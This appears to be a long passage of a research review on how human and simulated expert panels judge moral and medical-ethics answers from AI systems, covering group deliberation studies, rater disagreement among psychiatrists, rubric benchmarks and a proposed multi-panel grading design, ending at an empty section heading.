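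Opinions were sharply divided, with 34 to 56 percent of people choosing 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Even so, about 73 percent of the final private ratings came from people whose trio had reached agreement.

A trio might agree because two members outvote the third, or because the person in the middle brings the other two together. Trios with answers such as 0, 5 and 10 agreed more often than trios with answers such as 0, 9 and 10, which suggests that outvoting was not the usual route. The difference was small in Buenos Aires, and some of it could arise without any discussion, because people's second answers tend to drift toward the middle. Better evidence of mediation is that trios were more likely to agree when the middle member felt sure and the member who found the behavior least acceptable did not.

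The middle member also had the most influence on the number the trio wrote down, and had more when confident. In a group of three, the middle member's rating is the median, so an evaluator could have calculated something close to the trio's number from the members' first ratings, without the two-minute discussion. The other two members had some influence, but neither a simple average nor one weighted by confidence gave the middle member enough weight to fit the results. A talk subtitled on Amara describes the groups' method as a "robust average", meaning one that extreme answers can't change much.

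Unlike the trios, the mock juries made dollar awards that went past the median. The trios used a scale with fixed ends and could give up without a verdict, which may have made it easier for them to stay near the middle.

Navajas and colleagues also used the average of each trio's private ratings to check whether discussion made people more extreme. That average moved away from the midpoint of the scale in 41.1 percent of debates, moved toward it in 42.5 percent, and did not change in the rest. Moves toward the midpoint were larger, at about 1.5 points compared with 1.1 for moves away from it.

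Some of the apparent polarization may be movement toward the median. A group of three people who start at 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3 and a median of 9. If they settle near 9, their average becomes more extreme even though they have only moved toward the median. That can't explain the juries' results, because Schkade and colleagues compared each verdict with the jurors' median.

The averages for the whole crowd hardly moved. Here they are, with the standard deviation (a measure of spread) in parentheses:

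| Scenario in Buenos Aires | Private ratings before | Trios' verdicts | Private ratings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incest between siblings | 2.3 (3.1) | 2.5 (2.7) | 3.0 (3.4) |
| Smothering the baby | 4.1 (3.7) | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.6 (3.5) |
| Abortion at 20 weeks | 5.0 (3.9) | 4.6 (3.5) | 4.7 (4.2) |
| Deleting the AI program | 6.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (2.9) | 6.8 (3.7) |

In three of the four scenarios, the private ratings were more spread out after the discussion than before it. But many individuals changed their minds. Among people with extreme views, 45.5 percent gave a different rating after the discussion, compared with 12.8 percent in a control group of students who rated everything twice without discussing it. In trios that agreed, the two members with the most opposed ratings also each moved toward the other's initial rating.

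If members of the same trio moved closer together while the crowd stayed just as divided, different trios must have moved further apart. People's views on abortion after the discussion therefore depended partly on whom they had sat near. Groups also moved apart when they discussed the Eiffel Tower. An evaluator who convenes only one panel would see its members come to agree, but could not tell that another panel might have reached a different conclusion.

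People also left the discussion more confident, by about half a point out of 10 if their trio had agreed and by about a fifth of a point if it hadn't. Confidence rose even though the trios reached different conclusions, so a rise in confidence isn't a sign that a panel's conclusion is right.

### Accepting harm as a group

Groups may also favor utilitarian answers. Utilitarians judge actions by how much good they do overall, so they would sometimes approve of a lie, or even a killing, that leaves people better off. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) found in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* that groups were more willing than individuals to accept breaking a moral rule for the greater good.

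In the first experiment in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021), 73 people in Munich met in 16 groups of four or five. They read 16 scenarios in which someone breaks a rule and does more good than harm. One character lies to collect money for people in need. Another says nothing about a friend's unfaithful partner to avoid disturbing a happy relationship, a choice somewhat like the daughter's.

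Participants privately rated the decision in each of 16 scenarios from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the scenarios for three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each one. Afterward, everyone privately rated all 16 again.

The groups' verdicts averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 for members' private ratings of the same kinds of scenarios beforehand. This small difference disappeared afterward. Members' second private ratings were about the same as their first, whether or not they had discussed the scenario. Many members apparently didn't hold the verdict they had agreed to as a group.

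Keshmirian considered three explanations, each of which predicts a different pattern:

- People want to look trustworthy, and others tend to trust people who stick to moral rules. Groups should then accept less rule-breaking than individuals.
- Discussion makes people reason more carefully. Groups should accept more rule-breaking, and members should still accept it in private afterward.
- Breaking a moral rule is upsetting, and company makes it less so. Groups should accept more rule-breaking, but only while the members are together.

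The results best fitted the last of these explanations, so the second experiment measured stress directly. Seventy people in 15 groups discussed eight scenarios by video call and filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. Their average ratings were 3.87 in private before the discussion, 4.11 as groups and 4.01 in private afterwards. Anxiety was lower after the group discussion than after the first private ratings, as the stress explanation predicts.

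But anxiety fell further after the second private ratings. If calm makes people accept rule-breaking, those ratings should have been the highest. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the discussion carried over, but acknowledges that this doesn't explain the ratings. People might also have become calmer because they were reading about the smothered baby or the unfaithful partner for the third time. No group rated the scenarios repeatedly without a discussion, so the experiment can't rule this out.

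The second experiment is also weaker evidence that the shift was temporary. More than half of the shift remained in the final private ratings, which did not differ clearly from either the groups' verdicts or the first ratings. With only 70 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference from either one. In the first experiment, too, people had just 30 seconds for each final rating, so some may have repeated the number they remembered.

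### Attention to consequences

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) tested another explanation for the shift. In the usual dilemma, the choice that does the most good also breaks a rule and requires someone to act. A group that approves of it might care more about the consequences, care less about the rule, or be more willing to act in general. A single rating can't distinguish these three reasons.

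The computational model uses several versions of each dilemma, which vary in whether the action does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids it or calls for it. Because of this variation, the model can separately estimate how much people's answers change with the consequences, how much they change with the rule, and how often people prefer to do nothing regardless of either.

The groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but they paid as much attention to moral rules and were no more willing to act. This counts against the simplest form of the stress explanation. If being in a group made breaking rules less upsetting, the groups should have paid less attention to the rules. Being in a group might still have calmed people enough to compare outcomes more carefully, which would fit both sets of results.

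Paying more attention to consequences may improve moral judgments. In a discussion of the daughter's case, someone might point out that the father could die without a will, and others who hadn't thought of this would be right to change their scores. But they would presumably still know it when they rated the case alone. The return to earlier ratings in the first Munich experiment is therefore hard to explain if participants had learned something from the discussion.

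Discussion doesn't always lead people to favor the greatest total benefit. Keshmirian cites an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) in which people discussed how to divide resources. Afterward, they paid more attention to whoever would be worst off, and the change lasted. The effect of discussion may depend on which considerations people tend to overlook when they think alone.

The riskiest part of a joint verdict on the daughter's question may be the advice to answer truthfully if her father asks. A nurse might privately think it wrong to lie to him but, in a meeting about how frightened he would be, go along with a verdict that allows one comforting lie. The evaluator would then mark down an AI answer for following a principle the nurse still holds.

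### The same shift in groups of language models

Evaluators increasingly use AI judges and may want to let several of them confer. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the Munich experiment on six language models. Each model first rated moral dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of it then discussed the same dilemmas for six rounds, instructed to work toward a shared judgment.

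The groups were more accepting than single copies when the dilemma involved directly harming someone, such as pushing a person to their death to save five others. In these cases, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not clearly change when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. The shift varied by model, from odds about 1.8 times as high for GPT-4.1 to about five times as high for Gemma 3. For GPT-4.1, the shift was clear only in groups of three.

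Members of a human panel can tell each other things they didn't know, but copies of one model have all learned the same things, so pooling their knowledge can't explain the shift. The cause may have been the conversation itself, the instruction to agree, or the chance to write much more about the case, and the experiment doesn't separate these. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

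The reasons for the shift differed between models. The published version of the paper describes some groups as less sensitive to moral rules and others as more impartial, meaning they gave more weight to strangers' interests. The evidence for greater impartiality looks weak. The earlier version reports that impartiality rose when the researchers pooled all six models, but the individual estimates are negative for five of the six. The estimates for willingness to inflict direct harm are positive for five.

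Asking a model to reflect alone after a group discussion is not enough to show whether it still holds the group's verdict, because the whole conversation remains in its context. A copy that has never seen the discussion gives an independent rating, and the evaluator should collect such ratings before any copies confer.

### When members don't hold the verdict

Suppose five panelists privately rate the AI's advice 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6. In the meeting they agree on a 6, but their private ratings don't change. If the evaluator publishes the 6, it will match the private ratings of only two of the five.

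These five have read the case, heard the arguments and had time to think, and three of them don't accept the agreed rating of 6. Their final private ratings are much better evidence of what people would endorse than the rating they agreed on to finish the meeting. Private answers after a discussion were also generally more accurate than joint answers on general-knowledge questions.

A joint verdict has an advantage, though, because panelists have to defend it in front of others, whereas nobody questions a private score. A panelist who hates emotional scenes might privately give silence a 9 for that reason alone. Defending that score to a nurse who has seen families regret their silence, he would need a better reason and might realize he doesn't have one.

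If her objection convinces him, however, his private score should also fall. If it only embarrasses him, he will accept a lower number in the meeting and go back to his 9 afterward. Either way, his private score is better evidence of what he accepts. The evaluator can't judge his reason from the score, so panelists should also write down their reasons.

A joint verdict can also show what people are willing to accept. For a hospital that needs one policy on disclosure, this may matter more than what each committee member believes.

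### When private views change

Discussion sometimes changes private opinions. Two large American trials tested sessions that lasted much longer than three minutes and gave people information as well as a chance to talk.

Scott Kim and colleagues tested whether discussion changes people's views on letting families enroll relatives with dementia in medical studies (*Effect of Public Deliberation on Attitudes toward Surrogate Consent for Dementia Research*, 2011). They randomly assigned 503 people aged 50 and over to three groups. One group spent a day listening to experts and discussing the issue, another received written information, and the third received nothing.

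Support for letting families consent increased among the people who attended the session, while views in the other two groups changed little. Most of the increase remained when the researchers surveyed the attendees again a month later. By then they were at home and had no reason to please the people they had met, so they were probably not just being polite.

The comparison with written information suggests that the session had an effect that reading alone did not. It can't show which part of the session was responsible, because the session combined expert talks, a chance to ask questions, and a day of hearing other people's opinions. A national survey that Kim and colleagues published in 2009, before the session, had found that most older Americans supported family consent. The session therefore moved people further in the direction the majority already favored, as deliberation did with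 the mock juries.

The second trial was about the role medical evidence should play in health care decisions. Carman and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input on Issues in Healthcare*, compared 961 people who took part in one of four deliberation methods with 377 who only read educational materials. The methods differed in length and in how people interacted. Deliberation increased knowledge and changed attitudes more than reading did, and participants said it had affected their opinions.

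Each of the four methods did better than reading on at least one measure of knowledge or attitude. That is a lenient test, since with several measures one might differ by luck. The gain in knowledge is still useful evidence, because questions about knowledge have right answers. People learned something, so at least part of the change in their attitudes could have come from understanding the subject better.

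These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people who had read a debate gained nothing more from discussing it. But those people had read the case for each side, whereas the comparison groups in the two American trials read information about the topic.

### Better reasons or shared pressure

A lasting private change shows that people weren't merely agreeing aloud to get along, but they may still have adopted the majority's view because it was the majority's. Keshmirian reviews experiments in which people learned what others thought without discussion. In one, by Cornwell, Jago and Higgins (2019), people who conformed to a publicly announced majority generally changed their private attitudes too. In another, by Rom and Conway (2018), people adjusted their public answers to suit an observer but kept their private ones. So learning the majority's view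 can sometimes change what people privately think even when nobody gives them a reason, and a follow-up survey wouldn't reveal that the reason was missing.

Running several panels helps to separate persuasion from conformity. If panels that started with different majorities end up close together, the arguments probably persuaded them. If each ends up nearer to its own starting majority, conformity is a more likely explanation. The trios in Buenos Aires look more like the second case, since the crowd's opinions didn't converge.

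Even that pattern could arise without anyone giving in to pressure. If four panelists favor silence and one favors telling the father, the panel will probably produce more arguments for silence. Its members may respond sensibly to every argument they hear and still end up with a one-sided view. Giving every panel the same written list of the strongest arguments for each side would reduce this problem.

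An evaluator could also give that list to people who never meet and never see anyone's scores. If their ratings move as far as the panel's, the arguments are enough to explain the change. If only the panel's ratings move, its members may have conformed, or they may have gained something a list can't provide, such as the chance to ask the nurse what families regret most.

Changing the assumed facts can reveal why panelists disagree, and it can also help show whether a panelist changed her score because of an argument or to match the group. Suppose she lowers her score for silence from 7 to 4 and says that families often run out of time. If she still gives silence a 4 when the father has settled his affairs, her stated reason no longer applies, and she may have been following the others.

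A panelist can pass this test and still have heard a biased selection of reasons. Medical researchers gain when families can enroll relatives in studies, and a doctor who runs such studies might unintentionally describe their benefits more vividly than their burdens. The panelists could be sincerely persuaded, remain persuaded a month later, and apply the doctor's reasons consistently to new cases. To find out how much the briefing mattered, an evaluator would need an opponent of the practice to brief some panels, and then check whether those panels still came to support it.

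## What happened when experts graded AI answers

Experts who grade AI answers mostly score them privately, as a RAND/UCLA panel does before it meets, and the researchers average the scores or report how closely the experts agree. Researchers usually leave out the meeting and the second private scoring, so nobody finds out whether two experts disagreed about the answer or only about what the question meant.

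### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists graded AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered risks such as suicide, self-harm, delusions and drug use, and varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the writer described it. In one, a man mentions his after-work routine has become more "elaborate". In a blunter version, he says he is drinking far more than before and that his wife keeps asking whether he is becoming an alcoholic. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

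The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the rating scales, scoring practice replies and discussing where their scores differed. Each then graded all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. They gave every reply eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Two scores were for possible harm and six were for quality, including empathy and "boundaries", meaning whether the reply was clear about an AI system's limits and recommended professional help when needed. The psychiatrists never met to discuss these scores, but the researchers interviewed each of them afterwards.

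The intraclass correlations for single raters ran from 0.087 to 0.295. Here are four of the eight, with each psychiatrist's average score:

| | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

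Suicide and self-harm were among the most divisive topics, and seven of the ten most disputed replies were about them. The psychiatrists' scores lay 0.60 points from their average on replies about suicide, compared with 0.46 on replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Replies about hallucinations were just as divisive as those about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic.

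In the interviews, each expert described a different outlook. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that could not. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. C stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and that an AI system knows almost nothing about who is reading.

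### The case against averaging

Suppose psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2. Their average is 3, which on this scale describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is slightly too bossy, a judgment neither of them made. The researchers argue that training a model on such averages teaches it a standard that no clinician holds.

They also call averaging a policy choice that nobody has openly made. Insisting on disclaimers may keep people from relying too much on an AI system, but it may also drive away someone who has no other help. Averaging sets the weight given to each risk without anyone having to defend it.

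The researchers doubt that more discussion would have helped. The psychiatrists had already attended a calibration session, and longer discussion might have produced conformity. Their outlooks differed, so agreement would have required someone to give up a defensible clinical view. Discussion also assumes there is a right answer to find, and B told the interviewer, "There's no blood test for a good response."

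The paper goes too far when it says that a larger pool of raters can't help. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k similar raters is:

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With three psychiatrists, this gives the figures the paper reports, 0.56 for active listening and 0.22 for boundaries. To reach 0.75, which researchers often call excellent, an evaluator would need eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries, which would be expensive but possible.

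A stable average would still depend on whom the evaluator recruited. If 32 psychiatrists thought like C, they would give boundaries an average score near 2, and 32 who thought like A would give an average near 4. Both panels would look highly reliable. The researchers' main objection therefore still holds, but it concerns validity rather than reliability.

### Two standards for one disclaimer

The dispute over boundaries may come from different scoring criteria rather than a clash of clinical philosophies. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96 percent of the replies that A gave a 4, but also to 92 percent of all replies, so A's score barely helps predict C's. C told the interviewer that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. For A, it was enough that a reply suggested professional help and didn't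 claim to be therapy.

The rating scale made this worse by combining several questions. A reply earned a 4 if it clearly stated the AI's role and recommended professional care when warranted. It earned a 2 if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. Many sensible replies fit neither description, because they recommend a doctor and don't diagnose anything, but never mention being an AI. A and C could have agreed about everything in such a reply and still given it a 4 and a 2.

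It would have helped to ask separately whether a reply says that it comes from an AI system, which anyone can check, and whether it has to say so. The psychiatrists disagreed on the second question, but they could have debated it once instead of expressing their disagreement 360 times through their scores.

The paper also seems to misread C's harm scores. C gave the highest scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, which the paper takes to mean that C saw the most danger, but a 5 for severity on the paper's scale means no foreseeable harm. C might have used the scale backwards, but that would mean C rated the typical reply close to the level at which death or irreversible harm is likely, which is hard to believe. More likely, C thought the replies were safe but cold, and unclear about their limits. That could still be a coherent outlook, but it isn't the one the paper describes. A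 moderator could have cleared this up by asking C what a 5 meant.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of the outlook from that person's general strictness. No psychiatrist graded the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement between them may come from each one's own inconsistency. They also explained their scores only after giving them, and people may then cite a single principle for scores they gave for several reasons.

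The study also didn't test whether discussion would have failed. The psychiatrists could have discussed the ten most disputed replies and then scored them again in private. The sleep technologists in Schaekermann and colleagues' study settled all 30 disputes they discussed. However, they shared definitions of the sleep stages, while the psychiatrists had no such agreement about what an AI system should do. If C had heard A's reasons and kept the 2s, that would have been much stronger evidence of a lasting disagreement than an interview.

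The missing context is harder to fix. B pointed out that a rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do." A moderator could tell the panel to assume a 40-year-old with a supportive family, but the AI system didn't have that information when it replied. Its reply had to suit anyone who might have sent the message. Grading longer conversations would at least show whether the system asks for the missing context, though the researchers warn that more turns could give experts more to disagree about.

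How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. If the same three psychiatrists grade two AI systems, C's strictness lowers both systems' scores and may not change which one scores higher. But if a company requires an average of 3 to release a system, C's strictness could keep it from being released. For such cases, the researchers recommend having experts state their outlook before they start grading and reporting the scores separately for each outlook.

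### Medical ethics, from GPT-4 to newer models

In an early panel on AI moral answers, Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024) surveyed six ethicists about responses from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to eight medical ethics cases (*Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*). GPT-4 averaged 4.1 out of 5 across six qualities. It scored highest on technical clarity (4.7) and non-technical clarity (4.4), and lowest on depth and acceptability (3.8 each). Without the two clarity scores, its average drops to about 3.9.

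The ethicists' intraclass correlation was 0.54, about twice the psychiatrists' pooled figure. But it came from only eight cases, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.71, and the two panels rated different material on different scales. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ethicists agree more than psychiatrists do.

The ethicists' comments are more useful than the average. They thought GPT-4 could identify the main issues but missed some of the subtler ones and misapplied some principles. For example, it sometimes treated a person's emotional state as a measure of their capacity to make decisions (Balas, 2023, *From bytes to bedside*). A system that made this mistake might tell the daughter to ignore her father's refusal because he was frightened, although frightened people can usually still decide what they want to know. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024), in *Large language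 models in medical ethics*, call such models "useful but not expert".

AI systems did better in later tests. Sokol (2025), in *Meet your new medical ethicist*, gave ChatGPT an honesty test that he had helped develop for doctors. It has 22 real-life situations about telling the truth, and six professors of medical ethics who were also doctors determined the correct answers. Sokol concluded that ChatGPT was now a credible ethics adviser, though he recommended a second opinion from a human on important matters. The daughter's question would fit well in such a test. But a high score shows only that ChatGPT agrees with six people who share a profession, and six Chicago physicians writing the answers in 1961 would probably have marked hiding a cancer diagnosis as correct.

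For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues wrote 60 short medical dilemmas without an answer key and asked five models, three times each, whether someone should take a proposed action. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 answered yes 39 to 44 percent of the time, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B did so 17 percent of the time. Pairs of models agreed 79 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.55.

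Each model was much more consistent with itself than with the others. It gave the same answer all three times in 85 to 100 percent of the cases, depending on the model. Someone who put a dilemma to one model three times would therefore usually see no sign that another model disagreed. The models' stated confidence would give little warning either, since they rated their own certainty at 0.77 to 0.90 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

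Three researchers independently labeled each dilemma by difficulty and by the ethical principles involved, then discussed their labels until they agreed. Two investigators also checked whether the models' reasons fitted their yes-or-no answers. But nobody judged whether the answers were right, so the results can't show which model gave better advice when two disagreed. The dilemmas were also very short, with a median of 18 words, which is probably fewer than the daughter would need to explain what her father had said.

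### Experts who write the criteria

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so some evaluators ask experts to write down in advance what a good answer should contain. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes one example, HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

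*MoReBench* applies the same idea to moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. For each scenario, one expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria and weighted each from −3 to +3. For the daughter's question, an answer might gain 3 points for asking whether her father's refusal is genuine and lose 3 for advising her to lie if he asks.

A second expert could then add or edit criteria, and the research team checked the result. This added another point of view, but it was closer to editing than to a panel, because the experts did not weight the criteria separately and compare their weights, and they did not vote. If the writer thought a criterion critically important and the reviewer thought it minor, the published rubric would show only the final weight.

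Different experts judged whether AI responses met the criteria. Two of them independently graded responses to 100 scenarios, agreeing with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then randomly chose one of the two sets of grades as the answer key for testing AI judges. This shortcut is reasonable when graders mostly agree, but it resolves their remaining disagreements at random.

This agreement is much closer than the psychiatrists', probably because someone else had already decided which considerations mattered. When that happens, a moral disagreement can affect every score without showing up in the reliability figures.

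The researchers checked whether their rubrics favored one side of a dilemma. For 30 scenarios, they asked one group of experts to write strong reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion and another group to argue just as well for the alternative. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. This suggests that a good answer could earn a similar score whether it favored silence or telling the father. But with only 30 scenarios, rubrics that leaned heavily one way could have canceled out rubrics that leaned the other.

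Length is another problem, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a score that penalizes long responses. It may be reasonable to want the daughter to get a full answer, but a list of every possible consideration would leave her to do the hardest part, weighing them, herself.

### Matching the panel for the wrong reasons

Even a perfect match with a panel's verdicts would not show that an AI system reasons well about morality. Suppose a system follows the rule "always respect a refusal". It will agree with a panel that favors silence in the father's case, and so receive full marks. But if he later asks outright what is wrong with him, the system will still advise the daughter to keep silent, because he once refused.

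Snoswell and colleagues add that in most tests, the researcher has already selected the morally relevant facts and left out the rest. They compare this to doing 99 percent of the work and testing the model on the last 1 percent. The daughter might mention her father's refusal only once, in the middle of a long message about scan dates and a quarrel with her brother, and a competent adviser has to notice it. Only one of the 69 papers they surveyed came close to testing whether a model can do this, and only three tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information.

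One proposal is to judge a model by what we expect of a reasonable person. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should be able to give adequate reasons for them. It should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable. The reasons it gives must also be the real basis for its verdicts. None of the 69 papers checked this last requirement, although about half asked models to justify their answers.

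A polished explanation can easily impress people, even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Snoswell and colleagues note that raters in several studies judged models' moral reasoning to be as good as people's or better, including one in which Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with a newspaper ethicist's. *MoReBench* goes further by grading the reasoning that models write before they answer. For many commercial models, however, only a summary of that reasoning is available, and the model may not have relied on the reasoning it wrote.

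Panels' verdicts are still useful. Somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and a panel's unanimous rejection is good evidence that an answer falls outside it. Changing the facts of a case, for example by having the father ask outright, can also reveal that a model is following a crude rule, without anyone inspecting the model's internals.

### Panels of simulated experts

Some researchers have replaced the human experts with language models. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduced ADEPT, a system for debates about medical dilemmas. It assigns each member of a panel a persona, such as a consequentialist or a disability rights advocate. In a demonstration, six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3, debated who should get scarce ventilators and then voted.

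Zohny ran the debate twice. The second time, a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist. Both panels favored a weighted lottery that would not take a ventilator away from a patient already using one, but they reached it through different arguments. At least three of the four personas that took part in both debates ended up with a different position in the second. The outcome depended partly on who was on the panel, as it does with human panels.

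These personas are not independent judges. If o3 is wrong about how many patients survive on a ventilator, all six personas may share the mistake. As with human raters, averaging can't remove shared errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, six personas reduce random error only as much as 1.09 independent judges would, and a hundred only as much as 1.11. Nobody knows the correlation for o3, but if it is high, adding personas can't help much.

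The personas may still disagree sharply, because their instructions tell them to take different views. A vote of four to two therefore partly reflects which characters the writer of those instructions chose. A simulated Catholic bioethicist's vote shows only what o3 expects such a person to say, not what a real one would accept after hearing the arguments. Zohny also warns that the model's own leanings may come through, and that personas can cite sources that don't exist.

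Using models from different companies should help. In *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, Khan and Prithula (2025) ran a Delphi survey with Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3. On a scale from 5 to 10, the models scored how much moral protection six things deserve when governments regulate AI in education. They then received the average scores and anonymous summaries of one another's scores and reasons, and scored again. The reported intraclass correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

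The first figure appears to be wrong. The published chart seems to list one model's first-round scores in the wrong columns. Its explanation under "epistemic integrity", meaning the truth and reliability of what schools teach, is actually about society, and its explanation under "data" is about schools. In the second round, the model also gave earlier scores for five of the six items that don't match the chart:

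| | Score in the chart | Earlier score according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 10 (unchanged) |
| Epistemic integrity | 9 | 8 |
| Society | 8 | 9 |
| Data | 7 | 6 |
| Educational processes | 6 | 5 |
| Institutions | 5 | 7 |

With the scores in the right columns, the first-round correlation is 0.75, so the models' initial scores agreed less than the report suggests. The mistake also seems to have affected the feedback, because in the second round another model quoted the chart's average of 7.67 for data instead of the corrected 7.33. The feedback apparently never showed the other models that one panel member had ranked schools above data.

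That model then changed all five scores and ended within half a point of the others on every item. Its stated reason was that the others' arguments were persuasive, for example about how much damage misused data can do, but it may also have been following the group. Discussion often seems to influence language models. In one case, copies of the same model became more accepting of direct harm after conferring.

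Close agreement between different models doesn't prove that they judge independently either, because they have probably learned from much of the same text and may share errors as a result. The 79 percent agreement in the study by Mitsuyama and colleagues could come from good judgment or from shared mistakes, and nobody can tell which without an answer key.

Khan and Prithula acknowledge that language models lack lived experience, and they recommend their method for early exploration, with human experts checking the results. In the daughter's case, a simulated hospice nurse could quickly list reasons for telling the father, and a human panel might find one it missed. The simulated nurse has never sat with a family that waited too long, so its score should not count as a nurse's vote.

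## A panel design for AI moral answers, worked through

An evaluator can build a procedure for grading AI moral answers from procedures that medicine and bioethics already use. This design takes private scoring before and after a meeting from the RAND/UCLA method, anonymous written reasons from Delphi surveys, and several small parallel panels from the experiments in Buenos Aires. Researchers have tested these parts separately, mostly on other kinds of questions. The design as a whole has not been tested, and the parts may work less well together.

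Suppose the evaluator wants to compare two AI systems. Each answers the same 30 moral questions from families, including the daughter's, which makes 60 answers. The panel ratings below are invented.

| Step | What happens | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluator fixes one question and a scale from 1 to 9, and tries them out | Panelists answer different questions |
| 2 | A lottery divides 27 people into three mixed panels of nine | One panel's makeup, or one odd meeting, decides the result |
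| 3 | Everyone scores all 60 answers privately and gives reasons | Panelists pick up one another's mistakes |
| 4 | Everyone reads the same anonymous list of reasons | Panelists follow the majority instead of an argument |
| 5 | Each panel discusses the disputed answers with a moderator | Misreadings and missing facts pass for moral disagreement |
| 6 | Everyone scores those answers privately again | Members go along with a verdict they don't hold |
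| 7 | Everyone scores them once more five weeks later | The effect of the meeting wears off unnoticed |
| 8 | The evaluator publishes the median, the spread and the source of disagreement for each answer | An average hides a split |

### The question and the panels

To limit the work, the evaluator asks only about acceptability: "Is this an acceptable answer for an AI system to give, knowing only what the person wrote?" The form lists the alternative, a reply that only suggests talking to someone the person trusts, and has a separate box for "can't judge".

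Khodyakov and colleagues recommend testing the questions several weeks ahead on people similar to the future panelists, and perhaps interviewing them. The psychiatrists' scale for boundaries might have failed such a test, because someone would probably have asked what score to give a sensible reply that never mentions being an AI.

Each panel has three health professionals, two people trained in ethics or chaplaincy, and four people who have been seriously ill or have cared for a relative who was. The lottery takes place within each group, so the panels differ only by chance. Khodyakov and colleagues also advise recruiting more people than the panel needs and generally keeping the research team off it.

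Six of the 60 answers appear twice in the first questionnaire, to show how consistent each panelist is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who rate AI answers often construct a preference on the spot, so some ratings may not express a real opinion. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

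Dropping inconsistent panelists is risky, though, because some may be inconsistent for good reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two kidney patients should get a transplant, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice 6 to 20 percent of the time. They were less consistent on choices that were hard for them, and people whose choices seemed to depend on many facts about the patients were less consistent than those who relied on a few. Dropping inconsistent panelists could therefore favor those who apply one simple rule. But someone who answers at random can also look as if they are weighing many facts, so the evaluator can't use the scores to tell careful panelists from random ones. It is safer to keep everyone and report how much the medians change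 without the least consistent panelists.

### Reasons without a tally

After the first ratings, the evaluator collects the reasons from all 27 people, removes names and scores, and sends every panel the same list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts, also shared anonymous reasons between rounds, along with charts of everyone's ratings.

This design leaves out the charts because a tally alone can change moral judgments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people judged everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users decide whether the writer is at fault. Some then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, without any arguments. They changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent in a control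 group that didn't see this share. When their confidence could still rise, it did so in 25.9 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group.

Chen and colleagues didn't test reasons, so their experiment can't show that a list of reasons works better. A list also gives one person's odd remark as much space as a point that 20 people made. That seems acceptable, because panelists can judge a remark for themselves and the evaluator will count everyone's scores at the end.

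### Which answers to discuss

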